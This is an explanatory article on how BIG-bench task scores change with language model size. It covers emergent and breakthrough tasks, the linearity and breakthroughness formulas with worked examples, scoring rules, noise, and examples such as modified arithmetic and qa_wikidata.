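# How BIG-bench tasks improve with model size: smooth, linear and abrupt scaling

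## What is BIG-bench, and what does it mean for a task to improve smoothly or abruptly?

BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark), released in 2022, is a collection of tasks for testing language models, which learn to continue text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, 450 researchers compiled 204 tasks. Teams from Google and OpenAI worked on it with a wider community of people in AI and software, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The tasks cover linguistics, mathematics, common sense, biology, physics, social bias and software development. Human experts also worked through tasks to check them and provide a score for comparison, although some tasks have no human score.

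*How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) takes BIG-bench's two aims from the project's own description: to probe the language models of the day and to extrapolate what future ones would be able to do. The second aim is harder because it requires that scores from small models help predict scores from large ones. On most BIG-bench tasks they seemed to, since performance rose steadily as models grew. On others, the score stayed near zero for a while and then rose sharply. If many tasks behave like that, testing small models is a poor way to predict what the next large one will do.

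### Models, prompts and scale

Researchers usually state the size of a language model as its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They also measure scale by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. A model family is a group of models of different sizes that one developer built and trained in a similar way. Comparing models within a family comes closest to changing size alone.

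*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known scaling curves for BIG-bench tasks, along with a table of the models tested. Four of the model families matter most here.

| Family | Developer | Sizes | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 8 | 125 million to 175 billion | 2.3 × 10²⁰ to 3.1 × 10²³ |
| LaMDA | Google | 13 | 2.1 million to 137 billion | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ to 5.5 × 10²³ |
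| Gopher | DeepMind | 4 | 417 million to 280 billion | 7.5 × 10²⁰ to 5.5 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | Google | 3 | 8 billion to 540 billion | 3.7 × 10²² to 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

These models and their curves date from 2020 to 2022. The public BIG-bench records cover a slightly different set of models. After filtering them, Ye and colleagues had 56,143 results from 51 models in six families: GPT-3, Gopher, PaLM and three sets of Google models labelled BIG-G. Two of the BIG-G sets differ in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word, so the models are less varied than six separate families would be.

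A scaling curve plots the score on one task against model size or training compute. The horizontal axis is almost always logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal ratios. On an ordinary axis running up to 175 billion parameters, seven of the eight GPT-3 models in the table would fall in the leftmost 8 percent. Developers also tend to make each model roughly two or three times the size of the last, and sometimes much larger. The largest GPT-3 model is more than 13 times the size of the second largest, and PaLM's three sizes are about a factor of eight apart. So a jump that looks sudden may mean only that the score changed somewhere in a wide gap between model sizes.

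A curve usually has much the same shape whether the axis shows parameters or training compute. Wei and colleagues drew most of their curves both ways and got similar pictures, because most of these model families raised compute roughly in proportion to parameters. That proportion doesn't always hold across families. Chinchilla, another DeepMind model, has a quarter of the parameters of the largest Gopher model but used about the same training compute.

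None of these models was trained specifically for the tasks. The researchers used few-shot prompting, which means they put a few solved examples before a new question and let the model continue the text. The model's parameters do not change. The BIG-bench curves that Wei and colleagues highlight use two examples per prompt, and the records that Ye and colleagues gathered use from zero to five. The examples show what the task is. They also show what form an answer should take, which matters a good deal under the scoring rules.

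### Scoring an answer

Two rules are central to the dispute over abrupt improvement. Both are all-or-nothing.

Exact string match gives a score of 1 if the model's output equals the target string and 0 otherwise. If the question is 100 plus 278, the target is "378", and the outputs "376" and "−9.34" both score 0, even though, as Quanta Magazine points out using this example, "376" looks much better than "−9.34".

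Multiple choice grade is based on the probability a model assigns to each of the listed answers. The score is 1 if the correct answer has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose the question is whether "not (True and False)" is True or False. The correct answer is True, so a model that puts 51 percent on True scores 1, and one that puts 49 percent on True scores 0. A smaller model that puts 2 percent on True also scores 0, so improving from 2 to 49 percent doesn't change the score on this question.

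Partial-credit metrics distinguish answers that are nearly right from answers that are far off. Token edit distance counts how many tokens, or pieces of text, would have to change for the model's answer to match the target. The Brier score and cross-entropy fall as the model puts more probability on the correct answer. All three measure error, so lower is better.

Every score also has to be compared with chance level, the score that blind guessing would earn. On multiple-choice tasks, chance level depends on the number of options. The Boolean expressions task has two, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, so guessing gets half of the questions right. On open questions scored by exact string match, chance level is close to zero because there are so many possible answers. A rise from 50 to 60 percent therefore starts at chance on a two-option task,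 but well above chance on an arithmetic task scored by exact string match.

### Three shapes of curve

The numbers below are invented to illustrate idealised cases. They are percentages of correct answers on an exact-match task for five models of one family, each ten times the size of the one before.

| Parameters | Steady rise | Plateau, then jump | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
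| 100 million | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 billion | 45 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 billion | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The steady task and the jumping task start and finish at the same scores but improve at different points along the way. A straight line through the first four rows of the steady column would predict 60 for the largest model, while one through the jumping column would predict 2 or 3. In those four rows, the jumping column also looks like the flat one, so a reader couldn't tell from the scores which of the two tasks is about to improve.

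Arithmetic is the standard real example of abrupt improvement. One BIG-bench task tests three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Wei and colleagues show that GPT-3 models score close to zero on it over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improve sharply at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA models follow the same pattern, but their jump comes at 68 billion parameters. The scale at which performance jumps therefore depends on the model family as well as the task.

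A flat curve likewise describes only the models tested so far. Word in Context, a test from outside BIG-bench, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than guessing when given one solved example. The makers of GPT-3 suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. But PaLM, which has the same basic design, later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters.

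Real curves are also noisier than the invented ones. One BIG-bench task on logical arguments has only 32 questions, so one lucky answer moves the score by about three percentage points. When Wei and colleagues sorted BIG-bench tasks by the shape of their curves, they left some out because the curves were too noisy or showed no clear relation to model size.

### "Emergent" and "breakthrough"

Two words for the jumping shape are in circulation, and writers often treat them as synonyms. They have different definitions.

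Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a few-shot task, this means that the score stays near chance until some scale and is well above chance after it. Wei and colleagues stress that, as a consequence, nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. Strictly, that is a further claim, because a score can stay at chance and then rise while some other measurement on the small models predicts the rise.

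Wei and colleagues set no threshold for "near chance" or "well above" chance. They sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand and listed a task as emergent only if two co-authors confidently agreed on it. They acknowledge that this is subjective, but argue that any numerical cut-off would have been just as subjective. That is a fair point, but a cut-off would have let other people apply the same rule to new curves. Wei and colleagues did publish the full list of labels, so anyone can check their decisions.

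"Breakthrough" comes from the BIG-bench authors, who proposed a pair of statistics, linearity and breakthroughness, that anyone can compute from a scaling curve. Breakthroughness is high when the overall gain is large compared with the typical step from one model size to the next. Chance level has no special role in it. (Wei was also an author of the BIG-bench paper, so these are not the vocabularies of two rival camps.)

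A task can therefore fit one label and not the other. If small models score 30, 32 and 31 percent on a ten-option task and the largest model scores 80, the task's breakthroughness is high because nearly all of the gain comes in one step. But the task is not emergent, because the small models were already well above the chance level of 10 percent. A task that stays at chance for three model sizes and then climbs in even steps through the next three fits the definition of emergence, but its breakthroughness is modest because no single step accounts for most of the gain.

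This happens with real tasks too. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), names three tasks that had high breakthroughness in the BIG-bench paper: detecting figures of speech, identifying chemical elements in the periodic table, and a modified form of arithmetic. Wei and colleagues, in their hand-made lists, classify the first and third as emergent but put the periodic-table task under "smoothly increasing". Any count of "abrupt" tasks therefore depends on which of the two labels is used.

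Academic papers most often use Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence, according to Berti and colleagues, but there are others. The media often call any skill that a model learns without explicit training "emergent", whatever the shape of its scaling curve. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) set a stricter standard, which requires evidence of a compact mechanism inside the network that explains the behaviour. Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and note that most of the abilities on the 2022 list have never been tested against it. By this standard, a jump in a benchmark score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Both BIG-bench labels are based on scores alone, so neither is evidence for or against emergence in this sense.

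### How much of BIG-bench is left to solve

The part of BIG-bench that people still run is BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of 23 tasks that a Google-led team made later in 2022. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the selection rules. The team dropped tasks that had more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human baseline, or any scoring rule other than multiple choice or exact match. They then dropped every task on which some model had already beaten the average human rater. So in 2022, the average human rater outscored the best reported models on all 23 tasks. Today's leading models get near-perfect scores on many of them.

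*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 benchmarks for saturation and describes BIG-Bench Hard as still unsaturated. This is compatible with BIG-Bench Hard being close to exhausted, because the paper's saturation index measures whether the five best models on a leaderboard are distinguishable from one another, not how high they score. The index divides the gap between the first and fifth scores by an estimate of the noise in that gap, giving a ratio R, and then takes exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the five scores bunch together and close to 0 when they spread out. On a test with 6,400 questions, a top score of 95 percent and a fifth score of 85 percent would give an index of about 0.01, which counts as low saturation even though the test is nearly solved. Akhtar and colleagues note that high saturation can also occur at low scores; five models that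 all scored 20 percent would give an index of 1.

Akhtar and colleagues left the full BIG-bench out of their sample because it has no sufficiently up-to-date leaderboard. The systematic records are therefore still those of the early models. New records would be of limited use for studying jumps anyway, because if the smallest model in a family already solves a task, there is no rise in performance left to measure.

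For this kind of test, developers now use BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a more difficult successor from 2025, and scores on it are also climbing quickly. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 21.9, 33.1, 53.0 and 74.4 percent for the four open Gemma 4 models of the standard dense design, which have 2.3, 4.5, 12 and 31 billion effective parameters. Their predecessor Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, scores 19.3 percent, less than even the smallest of them. The Gemma 4 scores rise steadily with size, but they are averages over many tasks, and single tasks can still jump at different sizes. Some of the improvement over Gemma 3 presumably comes from the new models writing out their reasoning before they answer, which the few-shot prompts behind the 2022 curves did not instruct models to do. Whatever the cause, the parameter count at which a task jumped in 2022 is a poor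 guide to the size a model needs for it now.

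## How are linearity and breakthroughness calculated?

Linearity and breakthroughness each divide a task's overall gain by a typical change from one model size to the next. They differ only in how they average those changes. Ye and colleagues quote the BIG-bench paper's descriptions of both measures. Linearity is "the extent to which performance improves reliably with scale", while breakthroughness is the extent to which a model can learn a task "only once the model grows beyond a critical scale". The formulas match these descriptions for simple curves but not for others.

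### The two formulas

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, write both formulas out. Take one task, one scoring rule and one model family, sort the models from smallest to largest, and call their scores y₁, y₂ and so on. Then:

I(y) = sign(argmax y − argmin y) × (max y − min y)

L = I(y) / √(mean of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

B = I(y) / √(median of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

L is linearity and B is breakthroughness. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) use the same formula for B but call it the emergence score.

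I(y) is the overall gain, the highest score minus the lowest, multiplied by a sign. Argmax and argmin are the positions of the highest and lowest scores in the list sorted by model size. If the best-scoring model is larger than the worst-scoring one, the sign is +1 and the gain is positive. If it is smaller, the sign is −1 and both L and B are negative. Error measures such as token edit distance therefore have to be multiplied by −1 first, or improving tasks would appear to decline.

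(Anyone copying the formula should avoid the version in Xia and colleagues (2022), *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, which has a misprint. It subtracts argmax from argmax, which would make L and B zero for every task.)

The denominators use the steps, which are the differences between neighbouring scores. Each step is squared, so a fall counts as much as a rise of the same size. L takes the mean of the squares and B takes the median. With an even number of steps, the median is the average of the two middle squares. With an odd number, such as the five steps between six models, the root of the median square is the median step size, ignoring sign, so B is the number of steps of that size that would add up to the whole gain.

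### Five worked curves

Suppose six models score 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50, a gain of 0.50. The first four steps between scores are 0.01 and the last is 0.46, so the squared steps are 0.0001 four times and 0.2116 once. The mean of the squares is 0.0424 and its square root is about 0.206, so linearity L is 0.50 / 0.206, or about 2.4. The median of the squares is 0.0001 and its square root is 0.01, so breakthroughness B is 0.50 / 0.01 = 50.

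The jump accounts for 99.8 percent of the sum of squares, so it almost entirely determines the mean. It doesn't affect the median, which would still be 0.0001 if the last step were 0.06 or 0.96. A large jump therefore increases both the numerator and denominator of L, but only the numerator of B.

These are the results for that curve and four others, all invented and all with a gain of 0.50:

| Curve | Scores, smallest to largest model | L | B |
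|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| One jump | 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.50 | 2.4 | 50 |
| Climb over two steps | 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.26, 0.50 | 3.4 | 50 |
| Climb over three steps | 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.18, 0.34, 0.50 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Jump from exactly zero | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.50 | 2.2 | undefined |

L changes gradually as the climb spreads over more steps, but B stays at 50 when the climb takes two steps instead of one, then drops to 3.1 when it takes three. The median of five steps is the third smallest, so B depends on whether that step belongs to the plateau or to the climb.

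The three-step climb has a lower B than the steady rise, even though it starts with a plateau. Its B is close to the minimum. On a five-step curve that never falls, at least three steps are as large as the median step or larger, so the total gain is at least three times the median step and B is at least 3. If chance level on this task is zero, the curve counts as emergent by the definition Wei and colleagues use, but a search for high breakthroughness would miss it.

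B can't be calculated for the jump from exactly zero, the clearest breakthrough in the table, because the median step is zero and the formula divides by it. This is likely to happen under exact string match, where several small models in a row can get nothing right. None of the three papers that restate the formula gives a rule for this case. Adding a small constant to the denominator would avoid dividing by zero, but the choice of constant would determine the result. B would be 50 with a constant of 0.01 and 500 with 0.001.

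### How large the numbers can get

L can't exceed m, the number of steps. The gain is at most the sum of the steps' absolute sizes, which is m times their mean, and that mean is never larger than their root mean square. L equals m only when the score rises by the same amount at every step.

A single jump with no other change gives L = √m. If the jump has size d, the mean square is d²/m, so the denominator is d/√m. No curve that never falls can have a lower L, because the square of a sum of non-negative steps is at least the sum of their squares. On these curves, L is an exact measure of how even the steps are:

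L = m / √(1 + c²)

Here c is the standard deviation of the steps divided by their mean. The one-jump curve has a mean step of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.18, so c is 1.8 and L is 5 / √4.24, again about 2.4. An L below √m means that the score fell in at least one step.

B grows without limit as the plateau steps shrink toward zero. Schaeffer and colleagues plot emergence scores for BIG-bench on an axis that runs to 600. On a metric that runs from 0 to 1, a score of 600 requires a median step of at most 0.0017.

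The range of L depends on the number of steps, so the same value means different things in different model families. The next table uses the model sizes that Wei and colleagues list. Its last two columns describe an imaginary task whose score rises by the same amount with every doubling of parameters, so its graph would be a straight line on the usual logarithmic axis.

| Family | Steps | L of a single jump | L of the straight line | B of the straight line |
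|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 7 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 9.3 |
| LaMDA | 12 | 3.5 | 11.0 | 12.9 |
| Gopher | 3 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

An L of 3 indicates a perfectly even rise for Gopher and something close to a single jump for GPT-3. LaMDA can have an L of 3 only if its score falls at some point, and PaLM cannot have an L of 3 at all.

PaLM has three sizes, so there are only two steps between them. The median of two numbers equals their mean, so B and L are always equal for PaLM. Both are 1.4 for a single jump and 2.0 for a steady rise, so on PaLM results alone, the tasks with the highest breakthroughness would be those that improve most steadily.

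### What the formulas leave out

The formulas use model size only to put the models in order. The straight line gives GPT-3 an L of 5.9 and a B of 9.3, whereas evenly spaced models would give 7 for both. The difference arises because the gap below the largest GPT-3 model is much wider than the others and contains 36 percent of the gain.

L and B are the same whether model size is plotted on a logarithmic or an ordinary axis. They therefore avoid the objection, made by some critics, that jumps are an artefact of the logarithmic axis. Wei answers that objection in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* by showing that a jump is still visible on an ordinary axis. However, L and B count every step between models equally, which makes sense only if each model is larger than the one before by about the same factor.

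B depends on which model sizes the developer trained. If the developer trained four more models inside the last gap of the one-jump curve, and scores rose evenly across that gap from 0.04 to 0.50, the curve would have four steps of 0.01 and five of 0.092. The median step would rise from 0.01 to 0.092, and B would fall from 50 to 5.4, although none of the original scores had changed.

B can go up in the same way. Adding two smaller models that score zero before the three-step climb changes the median step to 0.01, which raises B from 3.1 to 50. Wei credits the linguist Tal Linzen with the related point that models with one or two parameters would perform at chance on nearly everything, so a definition of emergence should perhaps state the model size at which the comparison starts. Stating the starting size would also help with B, since testing enough tiny models can make almost any task look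 like a breakthrough.

On a curve that never falls, the order of the steps affects neither L nor B, so neither measure shows where the jump comes. The scores 0, 0.46, 0.47, 0.48, 0.49 and 0.50 give an L of 2.4 and a B of 50, the same values as the one-jump curve, but here the second-smallest model already gets most of the largest model's score. The formula doesn't include the "critical scale" from the verbal description, so a task that levels off early can also have a high B.

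Adding 0.25 to every score changes neither linearity nor breakthroughness, so both are the same whether the plateau is at chance or well above it.

**The size of the gain.** Dividing every score by 50 also leaves B unchanged, so a task that rises from 0 to 0.01 can have the same B as one that rises from 0 to 0.50. If the largest of six models gets one question right on a 100-question test and the others get none, the scores are five zeros and 0.01, and B is undefined. B is also undefined for a real jump from zero to 0.50, so a single lucky answer can produce the same result as a large gain.

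I(y) is the difference between the best and worst scores, whichever models they come from, and it is negative when the best score comes from the smaller of the two models. Wei points to tasks on which performance falls over several model sizes and then spikes. If the scores, from the smallest model to the largest, are 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.29, the smallest model has the best score, so I(y) is −0.20 and B is −4. If the last score is 0.31 instead, I(y) is +0.21 and B is 4.2. A difference of two percentage points changes the sign of B, though in both cases the largest model performs about as well as the smallest.

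### Noise

Scores on a finite test depend partly on chance. Schaeffer and colleagues treat one divided by the number of questions as the resolution of a test, the smallest difference it can show. Ye and colleagues dropped BIG-bench subtasks with fewer than 100 examples because small samples make scores too variable. Even with 100 four-option questions, the score of a model that guesses at random has a standard error of about four percentage points.

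Noise of that size can keep B low even when there is a jump. Suppose the small models are guessing on such a test and score 0.25, 0.29, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.24, and the largest then scores 0.75. The median step size is 0.04 and B is 13. On an exact-match task where the small models score exactly zero, a jump of about the same height makes B undefined, or very large if a few small models get an occasional question right. Ranking tasks by B therefore favours exact-match tasks over multiple-choice ones, even when the improvement is equally sudden.

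Errors also lower the scores of steady curves. If errors of 0.03 turn the steady rise into 0, 0.13, 0.17, 0.33, 0.37 and 0.50, L falls from 5 to 4.5 and B from 5 to 3.8. A task on which nothing improves still gets a non-zero gain, because I(y) is calculated from the highest and lowest scores, which differ by chance.

The amount of noise also depends on the scoring rule. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) compares all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones for a set of 7-billion-parameter models trained from different random seeds. The continuous scores had a considerably higher signal-to-noise ratio on every benchmark. So when changing the scoring rule changes L or B, some of the difference may come from less noise in the measurements.

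### What a cut-off can establish

Turning either statistic into a label requires choosing a cut-off. Suppose a task counts as a breakthrough if B is at least 50. With six models, at least three of the five steps must then each be no more than 2 percent of the gain, so the other two must account for at least 94 percent of it.

With LaMDA's 13 sizes, the same cut-off guarantees much less. It ensures only that seven of the twelve steps are small and that the other five account for at least 86 percent of the gain. The last five steps run from 2.1 billion to 137 billion parameters, so a task could pass by improving evenly over that 65-fold increase in size, which few people would call abrupt.

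A cut-off on L works best as a test of steadiness. When L is close to the number of steps, the score must rise by nearly the same amount at each step, though that amount may be tiny. A low L is harder to interpret because it can come from one large jump or from a score that fluctuates. B helps distinguish the two cases, since it is very high for a clean jump and usually low for a fluctuating score.

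Researchers who used the statistics did not rely on them alone. Xia and colleagues applied both to OPT, a family of models from Meta, to pick out steady tasks and breakthrough tasks, but found them insufficient and also checked the curves by hand. Schaeffer and colleagues write that their emergence score "only suggests emergence", so they also analysed the hand-made labels. They used the score to count the metrics under which possible emergent abilities appear. King (2024), in journal club notes on their paper, also titled *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, reports that the group couldn't tell how Schaeffer and colleagues had chosen the cut-off.

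Schaeffer and colleagues warn that BIG-bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model family that some curves could look emergent by chance. They put the total at about a million, but their figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics per task and 10 model families) multiply to 88,000. If one in a thousand of those curves passed a cut-off by chance, 88 would still pass.

A label obtained this way applies only to one set of measurements. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) defines emergence as a property of a combination of model family, task, metric and prompt, and limits its classifications to the model sizes tested. L and B should be limited in the same way, and perhaps also to the training run, since Zhao and colleagues found that different random seeds could give smooth or abrupt curves on the same task.

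A high B does not show that the jump was unpredictable. Calculating B requires the large model's score, and the formula uses no information about the small models except their scores.

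## Which tasks scored as breakthroughs, and which as linear?

The BIG-bench paper rates modified arithmetic as high in breakthroughness, and qa_wikidata and linguistic_mappings as high in linearity, according to Ye and colleagues. Berti and colleagues also count figure-of-speech detection and the periodic-table task as breakthroughs. Transliteration from phonetic symbols, word unscrambling and repeat copy logic are other common examples of abrupt improvement. Wei and colleagues labelled these three tasks "emergent" in lists they compiled by hand.

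None of the sample questions below comes from BIG-bench itself, but they follow the form of the real ones.

### Modified arithmetic

Each question gives the model five worked sums and a sixth to complete, with an arrow in place of the equals sign. According to MERA, a Russian benchmark that reuses the task, the arrow can mean either "equals" or "plus one equals". A shortened "plus one" question might give "200 + 150 → 351" and "412 + 30 → 443", followed by "120 + 304 →". The correct answer is 425. Scoring is by exact string match, so the ordinary sum, 424, scores zero.

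There are six subtasks of 1,000 questions each: three-digit addition, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication, all with and without the extra one. A model that did ordinary arithmetic perfectly but always ignored the extra one would score 50 percent overall. The small GPT-3 and LaMDA models score close to zero, so they must be getting the ordinary sums wrong too. The jump therefore can't come only from larger models picking up the unusual rule. (People find the whole task easy. MERA's human score, on its own version, is 99.9 percent.)

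The best-known "arithmetic" curve in the debate over emergence comes from this task, according to an appendix to Wei and colleagues' paper. BIG-bench also has a plain arithmetic task, which Google's task index describes as the four basic operations. Wei and colleagues note that it emerges at 1 billion parameters, and they leave it out of their main categories. They classify other arithmetic tasks differently, listing five versions of a "simple arithmetic" task as smoothly increasing and multistep arithmetic as flat.

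### Other abrupt tasks

In the International Phonetic Alphabet transliteration task, the model turns phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. For example, "ðə dɒɡ ɪz əsliːp" should become "the dog is asleep". Wei and colleagues plot the task's BLEU score, which measures how many words and short phrases the output shares with the target. BLEU gives partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain this jump. But the standard version multiplies the match rates for phrases of one to four words, so a short output with several correct words but no correct four-word phrase can score close to zero.

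Word unscrambling asks the model to complete prompts such as "The word tbale is a scrambled version of the English word", where the answer is "table". A copy of the dataset on Hugging Face lists one to four accepted answers per question, presumably because some sets of letters spell more than one word ("bleat" would also work here). Scoring is by exact string match, so "tabel" gets no credit.

Repeat copy logic tests whether a model can follow instructions about repeating words. If the instruction is "Say lamp three times, and say green after the second lamp", the answer is "lamp lamp green lamp". An answer with one word out of place scores zero. Wei and colleagues argue that exact match is the only sensible rule for this task and for unscrambling, since both test whether the model can manipulate the words it is given. That seems right for repeat copy logic, because putting the words in the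 correct order is part of what the task tests.

Figure-of-speech detection is a multiple-choice task. The model reads a sentence such as "The old car coughed and complained up the hill" and chooses a label such as simile, metaphor or personification. Wei and colleagues list it among the tasks on which GPT-3 or LaMDA first beat chance, but don't give the model size at which this happened. The evidence for a jump is weak because the task has few questions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) leaves it out for this reason, although it finds clear tipping points on three other BIG-bench tasks. On Meta's OPT models, figure-of-speech detection counts as linear.

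The periodic-table task asks for facts about chemical elements, such as which element has atomic number 11 (sodium). It needs no calculation and hardly any reasoning, which makes its high breakthroughness surprising. Wei and colleagues judged its curve to be smooth, so it has no emergence threshold.

### Where the curves turn

Wei and colleagues give the scale at which several of these abilities appear. The table combines those thresholds with their list of model sizes. It also includes Persian question answering, a multiple-choice task they plot alongside modified arithmetic, transliteration and unscrambling. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

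| Task | Family | Next smaller model | First model above chance | Its training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 6.7 | 13 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 | 175 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Modified arithmetic | GPT-3 | 6.7 | 13 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Modified arithmetic | LaMDA | 29 | 68 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Persian question answering | PaLM | 8 | 62 | 2.9 × 10²³ |

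The gap between the two sizes is narrow for modified arithmetic on GPT-3 but very wide for four- and five-digit sums. A 20-billion-parameter GPT-3 model might have solved those sums, but OpenAI didn't train one.

Neither parameter count nor training compute alone determines the threshold at which performance jumps. GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter model has passed this threshold on modified arithmetic, but LaMDA's 29-billion-parameter model hasn't, even though it has more than twice as many parameters and used almost exactly as much training compute. Something else about the two model families must matter, such as their training data or how they split numbers into tokens.

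Wei and colleagues say that transliteration, unscrambling and Persian question answering start to improve at around the same model scale as modified arithmetic. Their LaMDA results support this for transliteration and unscrambling, where the error rate stays near 100 percent up to about 27 billion parameters. But they also list Persian question answering among the tasks on which the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models were still near chance. PaLM did better on these tasks with 62 billion parameters, although it was smaller than both models and used less training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that this was partly because PaLM's training data included more languages than LaMDA's.

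### Tasks with high linearity

The questions in qa_wikidata come from Wikidata, a public database of facts linked to Wikipedia. The model completes statements such as "The official language of Brazil is", where the answer is "Portuguese".

In linguistic_mappings, the model changes the form of a word or sentence. The subtasks include regular and irregular past tenses and plurals, so the model would typically have to give the past tense of "sing" or the plural of "goose".

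In both tasks the model writes its own answer. For written answers, the records Ye and colleagues kept use either exact string match or ROUGE, another measure of overlapping words. Neither curve has a turning point.

A test of separate facts should improve steadily with model size, even under an all-or-nothing rule, because some facts appear in the training text thousands of times and others only once or twice. If larger models retain rarer facts, each increase in size adds some correct answers. Each question may go from wrong to right in one step, but the questions do so at different sizes, so the average rises smoothly. Irregular verbs and plurals probably work in much the same way, since models should learn common forms before rare ones.

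A task's score will jump if many of its questions become answerable at about the same model size. This is plausible for modified arithmetic, where all the questions within a subtask require the same procedure. It might also explain the jump on the periodic-table task. The same tables and textbooks list all the elements together, so a model may learn many of them at about the same point. The periodic-table explanation is a guess that the scaling curve can't confirm.

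### The breakthroughs on OPT

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* covers six OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. From 74 multiple-choice tasks, it identifies 12 linear tasks and six breakthrough tasks. These classifications are separate from the scores in the BIG-bench paper.

Six tasks scored as breakthroughs: describing a line of code, knowing about human organs and senses, judging whether phrases are related, matching Swahili proverbs to English ones, answering questions about the Tao, and understanding implied answers. In the last task, the model has to decide whether a reply means yes or no, for example when someone asks "Is the bakery open?" and is told "It's a public holiday".

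The linear tasks include working out dates, classifying the intent behind a request, and parsing sentences with nonsense words. In the parsing task, a model might have to find the verb in "The glimber plonked the dask". In undo_permutation, also a linear task, the model gets a sentence with words in the wrong places, such as "The milk drank the cat", and has to identify which words to swap.

Average accuracy on the six breakthrough tasks climbs steeply once a model's perplexity falls below 8, whereas on the linear tasks it rises gradually. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text, and a value of 8 means roughly that its predictions are as uncertain as a choice between eight equally likely tokens. A perplexity threshold is in one way more useful than a parameter count, because it also applies to a model partway through training. But perplexity depends on the text and tokens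 used to measure it, so 8 would not mean the same thing for GPT-3 or PaLM.

### Knowledge, steps and brittle metrics

The contrast between qa_wikidata and modified arithmetic suggests that tasks that improve gradually mostly test knowledge and memorised material, while those that improve abruptly require several steps or have a brittle, all-or-nothing metric. Wei and colleagues cite the BIG-bench paper on the importance of the metric.

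Tasks that require several steps can produce a jump in scores for two reasons. First, the chances of getting each step right multiply. Suppose a task has five independent steps, all of which must be right, and the chance of getting each one right rises evenly across three models, from 50 to 70 to 90 percent. The score then rises from 3 to 17 to 59 percent. Second, Wei and colleagues suggest that smaller models may have too few layers. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a problem that needs a certain number of sequential steps may need at least a proportional number of layers. A model with too few would fail even if it had learned each step well.

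The claim about knowledge is less certain, because Wei and colleagues also use knowledge to explain jumps. They suggest that a model may need enough parameters to hold a compressed version of the relevant facts before it can answer questions well. Their example is MMLU, an exam-style test that covers 57 subjects and isn't part of BIG-bench. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer do no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion do much better. But MMLU is weak evidence about knowledge alone, because it includes subjects such as mathematics and law and so doesn't test only simple recall.

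*Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on Gopher, offers some support for the explanation. It groups 62 BIG-bench tasks by category and finds large improvements for Gopher on memorisation tasks, while scale doesn't appear to help on multi-step tasks. The category averages are rough because a category can contain from one to 49 tasks, and the same task can count in several categories. They also show no improvement on multi-step tasks, which is different from abrupt improvement.

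Individual tasks fit the explanation less well. The rows of the table below group some of them by what they mainly require, which is a matter of judgement. The columns follow Wei and colleagues' labels, except for the periodic-table task, which is under "abrupt" because of its high breakthroughness.

| Mainly requires | Gradual | Abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | qa_wikidata, general knowledge | Periodic table, Hindu knowledge |
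| Several steps | Date understanding, object counting, undo_permutation | Modified arithmetic, logical deduction, repeat copy logic |

General knowledge improved smoothly and Hindu knowledge was emergent, though both test facts. Hindu mythology may be rarer in the training text, in which case rarity matters as well as the type of task. Date understanding often requires a model to work out today's date from a clue and then count forwards or backwards, but it is gradual both in Wei and colleagues' lists and on OPT. Figure-of-speech detection fits neither row, since it calls for a single judgement about a sentence.

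These exceptions don't refute the claim, which is only about what is usual, but "several steps or a brittle metric" could describe nearly every task. Most BIG-bench tasks use exact match or multiple choice, so almost any abrupt task with only one step can count as having a brittle metric. Gradual tasks often use the same scoring methods, so a useful explanation would have to account for why the metric is brittle for phrase relatedness but not for date understanding.

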